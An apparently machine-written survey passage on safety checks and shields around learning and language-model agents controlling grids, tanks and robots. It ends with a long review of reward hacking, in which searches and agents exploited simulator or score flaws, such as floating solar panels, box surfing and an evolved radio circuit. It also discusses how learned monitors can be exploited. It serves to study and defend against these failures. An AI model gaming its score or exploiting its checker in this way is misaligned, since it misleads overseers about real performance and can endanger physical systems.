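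A check that simulates recoveries has to track a set of possible states instead of a single path. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots with uncertain positions and speeds, and the calculation took only about 2 milliseconds. But the sets grew with every step, because a stored plan doesn't correct for the robots drifting off course. Such a check will reject more safe plans the further ahead it has to simulate. A backup controller that responds to new measurements can keep the sets smaller.

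In the microgrid study, the team derived the barrier function from a simpler model than the one in RTDS. In the configuration used to test the switching point, the two models' voltages differed by at most 0.08%, and the monitor left a margin of 0.46%. The margin was large enough in those tests, but the proof assumed an exact model. The team's later paper, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), extends the method to approximate models with a known error bound and to equipment that switches between modes, such as a battery that charges and discharges.

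An unexpected disturbance can still push the system outside the safe set. A barrier filter may then find no action that satisfies its condition, so the designer has to decide in advance what the system should do in that case. Hobbs and colleagues recommend switching to a backup controller that pulls the system back towards the safe set.

Delay also uses up the margin. Suppose the check on the tank runs every 2 minutes and reads a level that is already 1 minute old. The water may be 0.2 metres higher than the reading, and it can rise another 0.4 metres before the check runs again. For the valve to start closing by the time the water reaches 9.6 metres, the check has to act on a reading of 9.0 metres.

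A delay in the agent's actions is less dangerous than a delay in checking them. In the microgrid tests, the neural network ran on a computer outside the campus, and its outputs took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than one control period, so each action arrived one period late. The monitor ran inside the simulator and compared each late action with the current state, so it could still reject an action that had become unsafe.

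Nesti and colleagues built this separation into hardware. They ran the neural network and the safety functions on the same chip but in two isolated systems, because a neural network's response time can vary widely. The safety system handles the sensors, actuators, monitor and backup controller. The team tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and it prevented failures that the neural networks would have caused.

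### How acceptable actions add up to a violation

If the safe set and the model are correct, a check can approve any number of actions one at a time, because each approved action leads to a state from which recovery is still possible. But actions that look harmless can add up to a violation if the check leaves out a quantity that accumulates.

An agent can use up a grid's reserve power over several commands. Suppose a grid has 1.2 gigawatts of fast reserve and needs 1 gigawatt to survive the loss of its largest power station without disconnecting customers. To save money, an agent issues three commands that each use 100 megawatts of the reserve for ordinary generation. Line flows and voltages stay within their limits each time, but after the third command only 0.9 gigawatts of reserve are left, so losing the largest station would force the grid to disconnect customers. A check that tracks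 the reserve would block the third command, which a check on only line flows and voltages would allow.

Wear and heat also accumulate. A large pump motor may tolerate only a few starts an hour because each start heats its windings. No single start breaks the limit, so the check has to count starts or estimate the winding temperature.

Commands that have not taken effect yet are easy to overlook. For example, water might take 20 minutes to flow down a channel from a gate to a tank. The tank's level is 8 metres, and it overflows at 10. An agent opens the gate enough to raise the level by 0.05 metres a minute. Seeing no change, it opens the gate by the same amount again after 5, 10 and 15 minutes. When the first water arrives after 20 minutes, the agent closes the gate, but the channel already contains enough water to raise the level by 2.5 metres, and the tank overflows. The level gauge read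 8 metres at each of the four commands. To prevent this, the check has to include the water in the channel in the system's state.

Attackers can exploit the way small disturbances add up. *Network-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Resilient Microgrids Under Stealthy Drift Attacks* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) studies small, slow disturbances that pass ordinary statistical tests but gradually lower a microgrid's voltage until it collapses. The paper proposes a barrier-based check at the actuators that accounts for delays.

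Several checks can also conflict, even if each works well alone. One filter might reduce a generator's output to protect a line while another raises it to protect the frequency. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it might avoid the ground by flying into a forbidden zone. A single check that covers all the limits can look for an action that satisfies every one, but it costs more to develop.

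Finally, an agent may stop halfway through a sequence. Suppose it is moving a town's supply from one power line to another, and both lines have to be connected for a few minutes, which slightly overloads a transformer. The transformer can tolerate this briefly, but if the agent crashes after connecting the second line, the overload continues until something fails. The stored plan in Black-Box Simplex can prevent this. The check lets the agent connect the second line only if the check already holds the command to disconnect the old one and can carry it out without the agent.

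## Shields around learning and language-model agents

A reinforcement-learning agent adapts to a shield's interventions during training, so it may behave quite differently once the shield is removed. Designers therefore have to consider what the agent learns from the shield, as well as which actions are safe.

### Solving a game to find the safe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield before the agent starts to learn. One of its examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and customers draw 0 to 1 litre. The equipment limits are that the tank must not overflow or run dry. An operating rule also requires the valve to keep each new position for at least three seconds to reduce wear.

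The team writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". With steps of one second, two of the requirements are

G(level < 100),

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The second formula means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. Limits on the present state couldn't express this rule, because it concerns a sequence of actions.

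The method also needs an abstraction, a simplified model with a finite number of states. The model has to include everything the real tank might do, but it doesn't have to predict the exact flows.

A program then treats safety as a game between the controller and the environment. At each step the environment picks any flows that the model allows, and the controller picks a valve position. The controller loses if it ever breaks a requirement. To solve the game, the program starts with all states in which no requirement is broken. It removes every state from which the environment can force the controller out of this set in one step, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region W, which is the finite-state version of the largest safe set. In game state g with sensor reading l, the shield allows the actions

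{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W },

where δ gives the next state of the game.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second. The shield never lets the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve then has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, and the highest level the model treats as safe is 99. When the level is low, the valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain in the three seconds after it closes.

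As with other safe sets, the guarantee holds only while the tank behaves as the model allows. The calculation also quickly becomes too large for complex systems. A grid with 20 lines that can each be open or closed has about a million switch settings, not counting the states of its loads and generators. Shields for power grids therefore usually simulate each proposed action instead of solving a game in advance.

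Some newer shields allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a toolkit that computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001. In a simulated world with slippery floors and lava, agents trained with these shields broke the safety rule only a few times. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

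### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the agent and replaces any unsafe action it chooses.

A preemptive shield needs an agent that can choose from a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield instead checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. This kind of shield can be added to almost any finished agent, including a language model that writes commands, and the agent needs no information about the shield. But the replacement may be a poor one. In the basic design, it is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance.

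The team's remedy is to let the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can carry out the first safe one. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best route. A power-grid agent could likewise submit three switching plans, so that if the first failed the check, the system could use a safe alternative instead of doing nothing.

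### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the agent proposes to open the valve, but the shield keeps it closed and the agent receives a reward of 1. The training data could record that reward for closing the valve or for opening it, or could record a penalty for opening it.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the agent's value estimates on the executed action, because otherwise they assign results to actions that never took place. But *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) notes that some algorithms have to record the proposed action, because they can learn only from the current policy's own choices. This works if the algorithm treats the shield as part of the plant. Proposing to open the valve at 95 litres then leads to a closed valve and a reward of 1, but only while the shield is on.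 A penalty discourages unsafe proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still make them. They therefore keep the shield on after training, with or without a penalty.

Crediting the proposal can also slow down learning. If a pump may run at no more than 80% of full speed, a filter turns proposals of 85% and 100% into the same 80%. Both earn the same reward, so the agent gets no hint that 85% was closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

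r′ = r − α ‖u_proposed − u_executed‖².

This penalty is 16 times as large for proposing 100% as for proposing 85%. Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on four simulated tasks, including keeping a building comfortable and its electricity bill low. With one of their two algorithms, the penalty greatly improved results on two balancing tasks, slightly improved them in the building, and slightly worsened them on a navigation task in which the best path runs close to obstacles. A grid agent might have the same problem, since the cheapest way to run a grid often loads some lines almost to their ratings.

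### Shields in training and in operation

The simplest approach is to train the agent as usual and add the shield afterwards. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a shield for household robots, tested on a control policy already fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations. Without the shield, the policy still broke a safety constraint in 52.6% of episodes. The shield reduced this to 6.1%.

An agent trained without a shield may keep proposing the same forbidden action, making the system jerk back and forth between the agent's choice and the shield's correction. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that most such shields intervene only when the agent is about to do something unsafe. By then, the remaining safe actions may all be poor.

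Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared agents trained with and without a filter. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use. The table shows the average score, out of 250, with the filter on and with the filter removed after training.

| Training | Filter on | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, correction penalty α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
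| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, most of the agents that had trained with it did better and flew more smoothly than the one that hadn't. But the agent trained with a light penalty depended on the filter so much that it could barely fly without it. A penalty of 10 removed this dependence on average, although the scores without the filter varied widely. With the filter off, the agent trained without one scored highest, but the score doesn't count violations, and all the agents broke the limits.

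In a plant, the agent should lose its access to the equipment whenever the shield is off, including during maintenance.

Training with the filter also reduced the share of training steps that broke a limit, from 82.8% to about 0.2%. This matters a lot for an agent that learns on real equipment, but less for grid agents, which train in simulators, where an overload does no damage.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield need not reduce performance in the long run. The proof assumes a perfect filter φ, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. An action is safe if the system is certain to stay in the largest safe set. The agent trains on the filtered plant, where proposing action a in state s has the effect of φ(s, a), and keeps the same filter in operation. If it learns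 the best policy for the filtered plant, it does as well as the best policy that never leaves the safe set, because the filter makes every policy safe and leaves policies that are already safe unchanged.

A real grid shield won't meet these assumptions exactly. Any margin for model error blocks some safe actions. The theorem also assumes that the plant's behaviour doesn't change over time, but a grid's behaviour changes as companies add lines and power stations. *FAITH* (2026), which trains agents with a learned filter, notes that the result doesn't guarantee anything about its own controller, because a learned filter is an approximation.

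Some researchers remove the filter after training. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a humanoid robot with a barrier filter and an extra reward for safe proposals. The real robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter. They removed it because humanoid robots have little computing time and noisy sensors. But *HULK* (2026), which uses the same approach on another humanoid task, acknowledges that the policy doesn't inherit the filter's theoretical guarantee. A grid agent that acts every five minutes has plenty of time for a check, so it has much less reason to give up the guarantee.

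### What an intervention count shows

The number of interventions may not be a reliable measure of how safe an agent is, though a falling number can mean that the agent is learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car's planner heavily at first and much less by the end of training.

The number of times a shield intervenes depends on the shield and the plant as well as on the agent. A shield with a large safety margin intervenes often even if the agent is good, and so does any shield when the grid is close to its limits. An agent trained with a shield may keep proposing unsafe actions if training didn't penalize it for them. A low count can be misleading too, since a shield with an outdated line rating lets dangerous actions through without recording an intervention. To interpret the count, an operator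 needs to recheck a sample of both blocked and approved actions with a more accurate model.

### A shield on a simulated power grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in Grid2Op, the simulator used in RTE's competitions. The shield simulates an action one step ahead and vetoes it if any line's loading would exceed its rating.

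Malik compares four variants: an ordinary "flat" policy, a simple policy with the shield, a hierarchical policy that proposes more abstract switching goals, and the hierarchical policy with the shield. Each run lasts 200 steps (16 hours and 40 minutes of simulated time) unless the grid collapses first.

On a 14-bus grid in normal conditions, the unshielded policy lasted 164.3 steps on average and a shielded one lasted 187.6. Random actions with the shield lasted only 102.1 steps, so the shield could not make up for a bad policy. Malik then tested the agents after a forced line outage and on a larger grid without retraining them.

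| Test | Variant | Average steps | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line outage, 14 buses | Flat policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage, 14 buses | Shielded policy | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage, 14 buses | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat policy | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
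| Large grid | Hierarchical policy | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The outage results contradict Malik's claim that the shield preserves as much as possible of what the policy intended "while guaranteeing feasibility". Peak loading averaged 1.14, so lines exceeded their ratings in at least some of the shielded runs, and the runs averaged 158 steps, so some ended early.

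There are several likely reasons. The outage can overload a line before the agent acts, and there may be no action that brings every line back below its rating. Malik's formula picks the safe action closest to the proposal, so it gives no answer if no safe action exists. Elsewhere in the paper, the shield replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing, which can also leave a line overloaded. A check that looks only one step ahead can also let the grid drift into a state from which it can't recover. At most, the shield guarantees that no line will be overloaded at the next step, and only if a safe action is available and the simulation is right.

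The large-grid results are no stronger as evidence for the shield. All four variants, including the unshielded flat policy, survived every run, and that policy's peak loading was almost as low as the full system's. The shield did lower the hierarchical policy's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87.

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, ran much longer tests on a 14-bus Grid2Op grid, lasting up to 2,017 steps, or a week. An ordinary learned policy without a shield survived for 1,679 steps on average. A program that simulated every available action one step ahead and chose the best survived every run. Their agents had a different set of actions from Malik's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that Malik's unshielded policy was weak, and that a one-step simulation can be more useful for finding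 a good action than for vetoing bad ones.

Malik also doesn't report how long the grid would survive if the agent did nothing. This omission matters because one part of the paper says the agent could only disconnect a single line or do nothing. An agent that hardly ever acted would also get very few vetoes, so the figure of 0.25 doesn't show that the hierarchical policy had learned to act safely.

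The samples are small, with 30 runs in normal conditions, 20 with an outage and apparently as few as five in other tests, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied. The descriptions of the setup are also inconsistent. The loading limit is 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another, and the list of available actions changes. The large grid has 118 buses in one passage and 59 lines in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. The text also contains a leftover instruction to insert the figures. The improvement from 50 to 158 steps is large enough to suggest that a shield helps a weak policy after an outage, but confirming the other differences would require a more careful experiment.

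### Learned guardrails for language-model agents

Guardrails for language models are usually classifiers that block text they label unsafe. In a plant, blocking an action can itself be dangerous. If an agent issues the wrong command while a tank is filling, for example, blocking the command leaves the valve open.

At the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented ReGuard, a guardrail that predicts the consequences of an action and proposes a replacement. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if the system has failed. For a shopping agent, for example, this could be the amount left in the budget. The value of a situation z is

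V(z) = max_π min_t ℓ(s_t),

the smallest margin that will occur if the agent follows the best possible recovery policy π from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable, so the situations with a V of zero or more form the safe set.

ReGuard uses a small language model, trained in a simulator, to estimate Q(z, a), the corresponding value if the agent first takes action a. In operation, ReGuard lets the action through if Q is positive and otherwise substitutes its own. It takes the same kind of text description as the agent as input, and it learns how the system behaves from the results of many simulated actions, so it doesn't need the equations.

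In one test, the guardrail steered a simulated car past obstacles using only a text description of their positions. The car reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guardrail given the exact positions succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, at its minimum reasoning setting and with no special training, succeeded in 39.5%, though newer models might do better.

ReGuard refused only about 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, but it approved 44% of those from which its recovery policy then failed to recover. The team concludes that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. A 44% rate of unsafe approvals would be far too high for the only check on a power grid.

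The team also compared ReGuard with a classifier that stopped the simulation when it detected danger. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the car could crash. The car didn't reach its goal any more often than without a guardrail. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the classifier had learned to recognize actions that lead to a crash at the next step, and by then it was often too late to steer away. ReGuard did better because the team trained its monitor and recovery policy together, so it intervened while there was still time to recover.

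In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. The ReGuard guardrail succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o, while an 8-billion-parameter model without a guardrail succeeded with five. With only eight carts, this is weak evidence that the guardrail helped.

### What physical and learned checks need to know

For power lines and water tanks, engineers already have at least approximate versions of the state estimate, model and limits that a physical check needs. If a line rating changes, they can update one number in TwinGridShield and the check is ready to use again.

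A learned guardrail doesn't need an explicit model, but it does need many examples with known outcomes. ReGuard got these from simulators, and Pandya and colleagues say that many agent tasks have no reliable simulator. ReGuard also learns a single definition of failure, so a new limit would probably require retraining. If a good simulator of the plant already exists, using it directly as the check is usually better than training a guardrail to imitate it.

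Learning can still help with the parts that are hard to compute. Oh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a backup controller for a simulated car, then compared two ways of deciding when to use it. The first relied on a learned estimate of whether the current state was safe, which greatly reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. The second simulated the agent's action followed by the backup controller, and approved the action only if the car came to a safe stop. It had no violations in any training run.

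A learned monitor may be the only option if nobody can express a hazard as a limit on measured quantities. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a safety filter for robots that face such hazards. The filter made a weak policy safer and rarely interfered with a strong one.

Advice to people is another such case, because physical laws don't predict how a person will react to it. Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard as a driving assistant that could only talk to the driver, who was simulated by another language model. They told ReGuard which way the driver should steer, so the test measured how persuasively it phrased the advice. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who responded only to urgent warnings, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

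A control-room assistant poses the same problem if it gives an operator a misleading summary of the alarms. A learned monitor might detect that the summary is likely to lead to a mistake. If the operator then orders a switching action, a network twin can still test the action against the line ratings. Replacing that test with a learned monitor would be risky, partly because an agent that trains against the monitor may learn to exploit its errors, as other agents have done with flawed simulators.

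## Agents that exploited simulators with missing physics

A simulator can be accurate for almost every action an engineer would think of and still score a few strange ones far too high. A handful of tests will probably miss these actions, but an optimizer often ends up with one because it keeps whatever scores best. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the score or the simulator instead of doing the intended task.

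### Why a search finds the errors

Suppose a simulator gives each candidate a score s = v + e, where v is the candidate's true value and e is the simulator's error. The errors may average zero over all candidates, but they don't average zero for the winners. If v and e are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_v and σ_e, a candidate that scores d points above average has an expected error of

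E[e | d] = d · σ_e² / (σ_v² + σ_e²).

If σ_v is 10 and σ_e is 5, a fifth of any lead over the average is error. The top scorer among 200 candidates would score about 31 points above average but would actually be only about 25 points better.

Software bugs do more damage than this, because their errors are rare but huge. If one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that quadruples its score, a test of 20 random candidates has only a 2% chance of revealing the bug. A search through 10,000 candidates will almost certainly find a candidate that triggers it and select it as the best. Most searches also build new candidates from the best ones so far, so a small accidental gain from a bug leads to candidates that exploit it more fully.

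A simulator learned from data is least accurate in situations that were rare in its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (2026) tested a neural network that stood in for a smart-grid simulator. The network was usually more accurate for an agent that acted at random than for a trained one, because the random agent stayed near states that were common in the training data. The trained agent steered into rarer states, where the network's errors could affect it even if it didn't exploit them.

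### Solar panels that floated in the air

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes the clearest case from energy engineering, a search for better solar structures. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, the sun is only about 20 degrees above the horizon, so a flat panel captures barely a third of the direct sunlight. Fixed panels that face several directions can collect more in the morning and evening. A 2012 study had already shown that an open cube of solar cells produces far more energy than a flat panel on the same roof area.

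The team looked for better shapes with a program called Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA. In ERA, a language model takes code that generates a shape, along with the shape's score, and writes a modified version of the code. The score was the energy the structure would collect in one day, according to a simulator based on the code from the 2012 study. For every six minutes of daylight, the simulator calculates the sun's position and traces a ray towards it from each small patch of panel. If the ray hits another panel, the patch is in shadow. Otherwise, the simulator calculates how much light the patch absorbs and follows the reflected light for one bounce.

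The simulator calculated light but not gravity. The first searches found designs with about four times the yield of the flat panel, and some of their panels floated without support. Sunlight at certain angles could pass under them and reach the panels below.

A coding agent, Google's Antigravity, identified the problem and proposed a connectivity check, which works as follows.

1. Convert the corner coordinates of every triangular panel to whole numbers, so that corners at the same point match exactly.
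2. Start with the panels that touch the ground.
3. Add every panel that shares a corner with one already in the group, and repeat until there are no more to add.
4. If any panel is left over, it is floating, and the design gets a severe penalty.

The check doesn't calculate forces, so a large roof attached to the rest of the structure at a single corner would pass, even though it would probably break off in the wind.

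With floating panels ruled out, ERA again found designs with very high scores. These designs contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The gaps between the panels were so small that the ray tracer did not treat the front panel as an obstacle. Simulated light therefore passed through solid material, and several panels in a stack could collect the same sunlight.

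The two exploits call for different checks. The stacked panels broke a physical law, since a beam of light can't deliver its energy twice. A conservation test, which compares the energy absorbed from each beam with the energy the beam carries, would have caught them. The floating panels would have passed the same test if the simulator calculated their light correctly, as it may well have. Catching them required someone to notice that the simulator left out structural support.

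Brenner and colleagues explain the second fix only briefly, mentioning penalties for overlapping panels in their conclusion without saying how the program calculates them. They also mention strict boundaries there, which stopped a third trick of placing panels outside the permitted space to avoid shadows. In each round, Antigravity and a human expert examined the winning designs, patched the simulator or the score, and started the search again.

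The table gives the yields after patching. The area limit is a multiple of the flat panel's area.

| Design | Area limit | Daily yield (mWh) | Relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| Tilted sawtooth | 3 | 1,837.8 | 1.82 |
| High table | 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (from 2012) | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity | 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle | 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

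The ratios are more informative than the absolute yields, which don't match the 20-metre-wide space the paper describes. A flat panel of that size would produce hundreds of kilowatt-hours a day, but the paper reports yields in milliwatt-hours, which fit a panel a few centimetres across.

Most of the fourfold gain disappeared after the patches. The best remaining design beats the human-designed cube by 2.9%, a margin small enough that another undiscovered simulator error could explain it. The high table is a more convincing success because it collects 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area. The waffle shows that the search also missed good designs. A limit of 20 times the flat panel's area allows every design that a limit of 5 allows, so the best possible result under the higher limit can't be lower.

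This was a design search, with no agent operating a plant. The floating panels wasted some computing time, and people examined the results before anyone could act on them. An agent that controls equipment may take an action that exploits a flaw in its simulator before anyone reviews that action.

A physics-based score is only as reliable as the code that calculates it. The solar slivers, for example, got their high scores from a ray tracer. *NeutronGym* (2026), which has language models design neutron instruments, states that its reward "cannot hallucinate, because it is a ray trace". A ray tracer doesn't make up plausible answers as a language model might, but its scores can still be wrong if its code is flawed.

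### Free energy from numerical errors

Evolutionary search imitates natural selection by copying the best candidates with random changes. Researchers who use it have known about such exploits for decades, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of them.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that could swim. The simulator used Euler's method, which calculates the next position and speed as if the current speed and force stayed constant for the whole time step. A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. If x is its position, v its speed and h the time step, the method calculates

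x_new = x + h·v,

v_new = v − h·ω²·x,

where ω is 2π times the number of oscillations per second. Without friction, the energy of the weight is proportional to v² + ω²x² and should stay constant. Substituting the new values shows that each step instead multiplies it by

1 + h²ω².

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a weight that takes ten seconds to swing back and forth gains only 0.4% in energy each second, while the energy of one that oscillates five times a second grows by a factor of about 12,000.

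The simulation method worked well for ordinary swimming, but some of Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. This caused simulation errors that pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Checking the simulator's energy balance could have revealed the problem, because the creatures gained more energy than their simulated muscles supplied.

A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search then produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps, and the simulator pushed them back out, which moved the robots along. The researchers had to set a minimum robot size, change how the program chose its time steps and add damping at the ground.

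In 1997, Robert Feldt ran a search for controllers that could brake aircraft landing on a carrier. It almost immediately produced controllers that seemed to stop even heavy bombers with hardly any stress on the aircraft. They applied a force too large for the computer's number format, so the value rolled over to zero. Comparing the force with the aircraft's change in momentum would have exposed this numerical error, because an aircraft can't stop without a force.

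Fixing one error in a simulator doesn't always solve the problem. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists who had supplied the energy model ruled this out, but the next search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### Box surfing and a flawed copy of a video game

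Reinforcement learning has produced similar cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. A flawed reward gives a high score to behavior the designers didn't want, while a flawed environment may let the agent achieve the stated goal by means that should have been impossible.

In a 2020 hide-and-seek experiment, agents exploited a flaw in their simulated environment. One team earned rewards for staying hidden and the other for finding them, in a playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The playground had no edges at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving, the hiders learned to block doorways with boxes and the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps, which was the sort of inventiveness the researchers had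 hoped for.

The seekers later found a bug that let them climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. A real person on top of a box can't drive it across the floor without pushing against something else, but the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The hiders found another bug that let them force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, so the seekers could no longer use it.

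In a 2018 experiment by Ha and Schmidhuber, the simulator was a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. They trained a small controller inside this imitation, where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. In some early runs, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, certain movements made it fade away.

The real game doesn't work like that. The controller had found movements that caused the network to make wrong predictions, and being able to read the network's internal state made them easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a controller can do well in the learned model and fail in the real game. Grid operators could face the same problem if they train an agent on a neural network that approximates power-flow calculations, particularly if the agent can read the network's internal state.

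### A circuit that obeyed every physical law

Even a perfect simulator wouldn't prevent every exploit. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular electrical wave. They tested every candidate as a real circuit by opening and closing switches on a board of transistors. They left out capacitors, which normally set the wave's frequency, so that the search had to find an unusual solution.

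The score rewarded a strong signal, a frequency of 25 kilohertz and a steady rhythm over a sample of two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio. The tracks on its board acted as an antenna that picked up signals from nearby computers, and its transistors amplified them. These signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well.

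The circuit broke no physical law, so no test of conservation laws could have found a fault. The flaw was in the score, which was the same whether the circuit produced the signal or received it. Bird and Layzell could have tested which was happening by moving the circuit to a room shielded from radio waves.

A building agent could go wrong in the same way if its only target were one thermometer's reading. It might direct cold air at the thermometer and leave the rest of the room warm. The air flow, temperatures and energy use would all be physically consistent, so a check would need a second thermometer elsewhere to detect the problem.

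### Batteries that charge and discharge at the same time

A similar problem occurs without AI in the optimization models that energy planners use to find the cheapest mix of power stations and storage that meets a climate target. *Renewable Energy Targets and Unintended Storage Cycling* (Kittel and Schill, 2021) explains why these models sometimes charge and discharge storage at the same time.

The cause is often the way the model counts renewable energy. A common rule requires

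R ≥ φ · D,

where R is the renewable energy generated over the year, D is the demand and φ is the target share. For example, let demand be 100 units and the target 80%. Wind and solar supply 78 useful units and coal supplies 22, and on windy days there is some surplus that the model would normally discard. Discarded energy doesn't count towards R, but energy lost in storage does. If storage returns 80% of what goes in, the model can send 10 units of surplus through it and get 8 back. The 2 lost units raise R to 80. The model has met the target, though coal still supplies 22 units.

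The remedy is to make renewables cover all the storage losses L as well:

R ≥ φ · D + L.

Now every unit wasted in storage raises the requirement by one unit, so wasting energy no longer helps. A partial remedy that makes renewables cover only their proportional share of the losses can make the problem worse. The rule becomes R ≥ φ · (D + L), and in the example each wasted unit then brings the model only 0.2 units closer to the target. The model therefore has to waste 10 units instead of 2, which takes 50 units of charging.

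Kittel and Schill tested 12 versions of the renewable energy target in a simplified model of Germany's power sector with an 80% renewable share. Only the versions in which renewables covered all storage losses prevented unintended cycling, and the versions with proportional coverage had the most. Compared with full coverage, carbon dioxide emissions were 25% higher if the target ignored storage losses and 6% higher if it covered them proportionally. Unintended cycling caused only part of this increase, because the weaker versions also require less renewable energy.

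The paper lists 18 European energy models or applications. Personal communications confirmed that the loophole had appeared in 12 of them, but it was unclear whether it had appeared in the other six. According to the journal version, *Renewable energy targets and unintended storage cycling*, the problem grows disproportionately as the renewable energy target rises, because high targets bring more surplus energy and more storage.

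Conservation of energy holds throughout, because the model accounts for every loss. What the model leaves out is a limit on the equipment, namely that a single battery can't charge and discharge at once. If c is the charging power and d the discharging power, the missing condition is

c · d = 0.

This condition isn't linear, so planners can't simply add it to a linear optimization. Many instead add a small cost for each unit of energy that passes through storage, which makes it cheaper to discard the surplus. Parzen, Kittel and colleagues (2022) ran 124 simulations for *Reducing energy system model distortions from unintended storage cycling through variable costs* and found that if this cost is too low, the wasteful cycling can remain. A solver usually stops once it is within a set tolerance of the cheapest solution, and if that tolerance is too loose, it can stop before it has removed the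 cycling.

An agent that plans battery schedules with such a model could make the same error. For a single battery, a runtime check can easily catch it by rejecting any schedule in which c and d are both positive at the same time. The check is harder for a large fleet, because charging some batteries while discharging others is physically possible and sometimes useful.

### The evidence on grid and building agents

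There seems to be no documented case of an agent exploiting an error in a simulator of a power grid, a microgrid or a building's heating and cooling. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because most experiments couldn't have revealed it.

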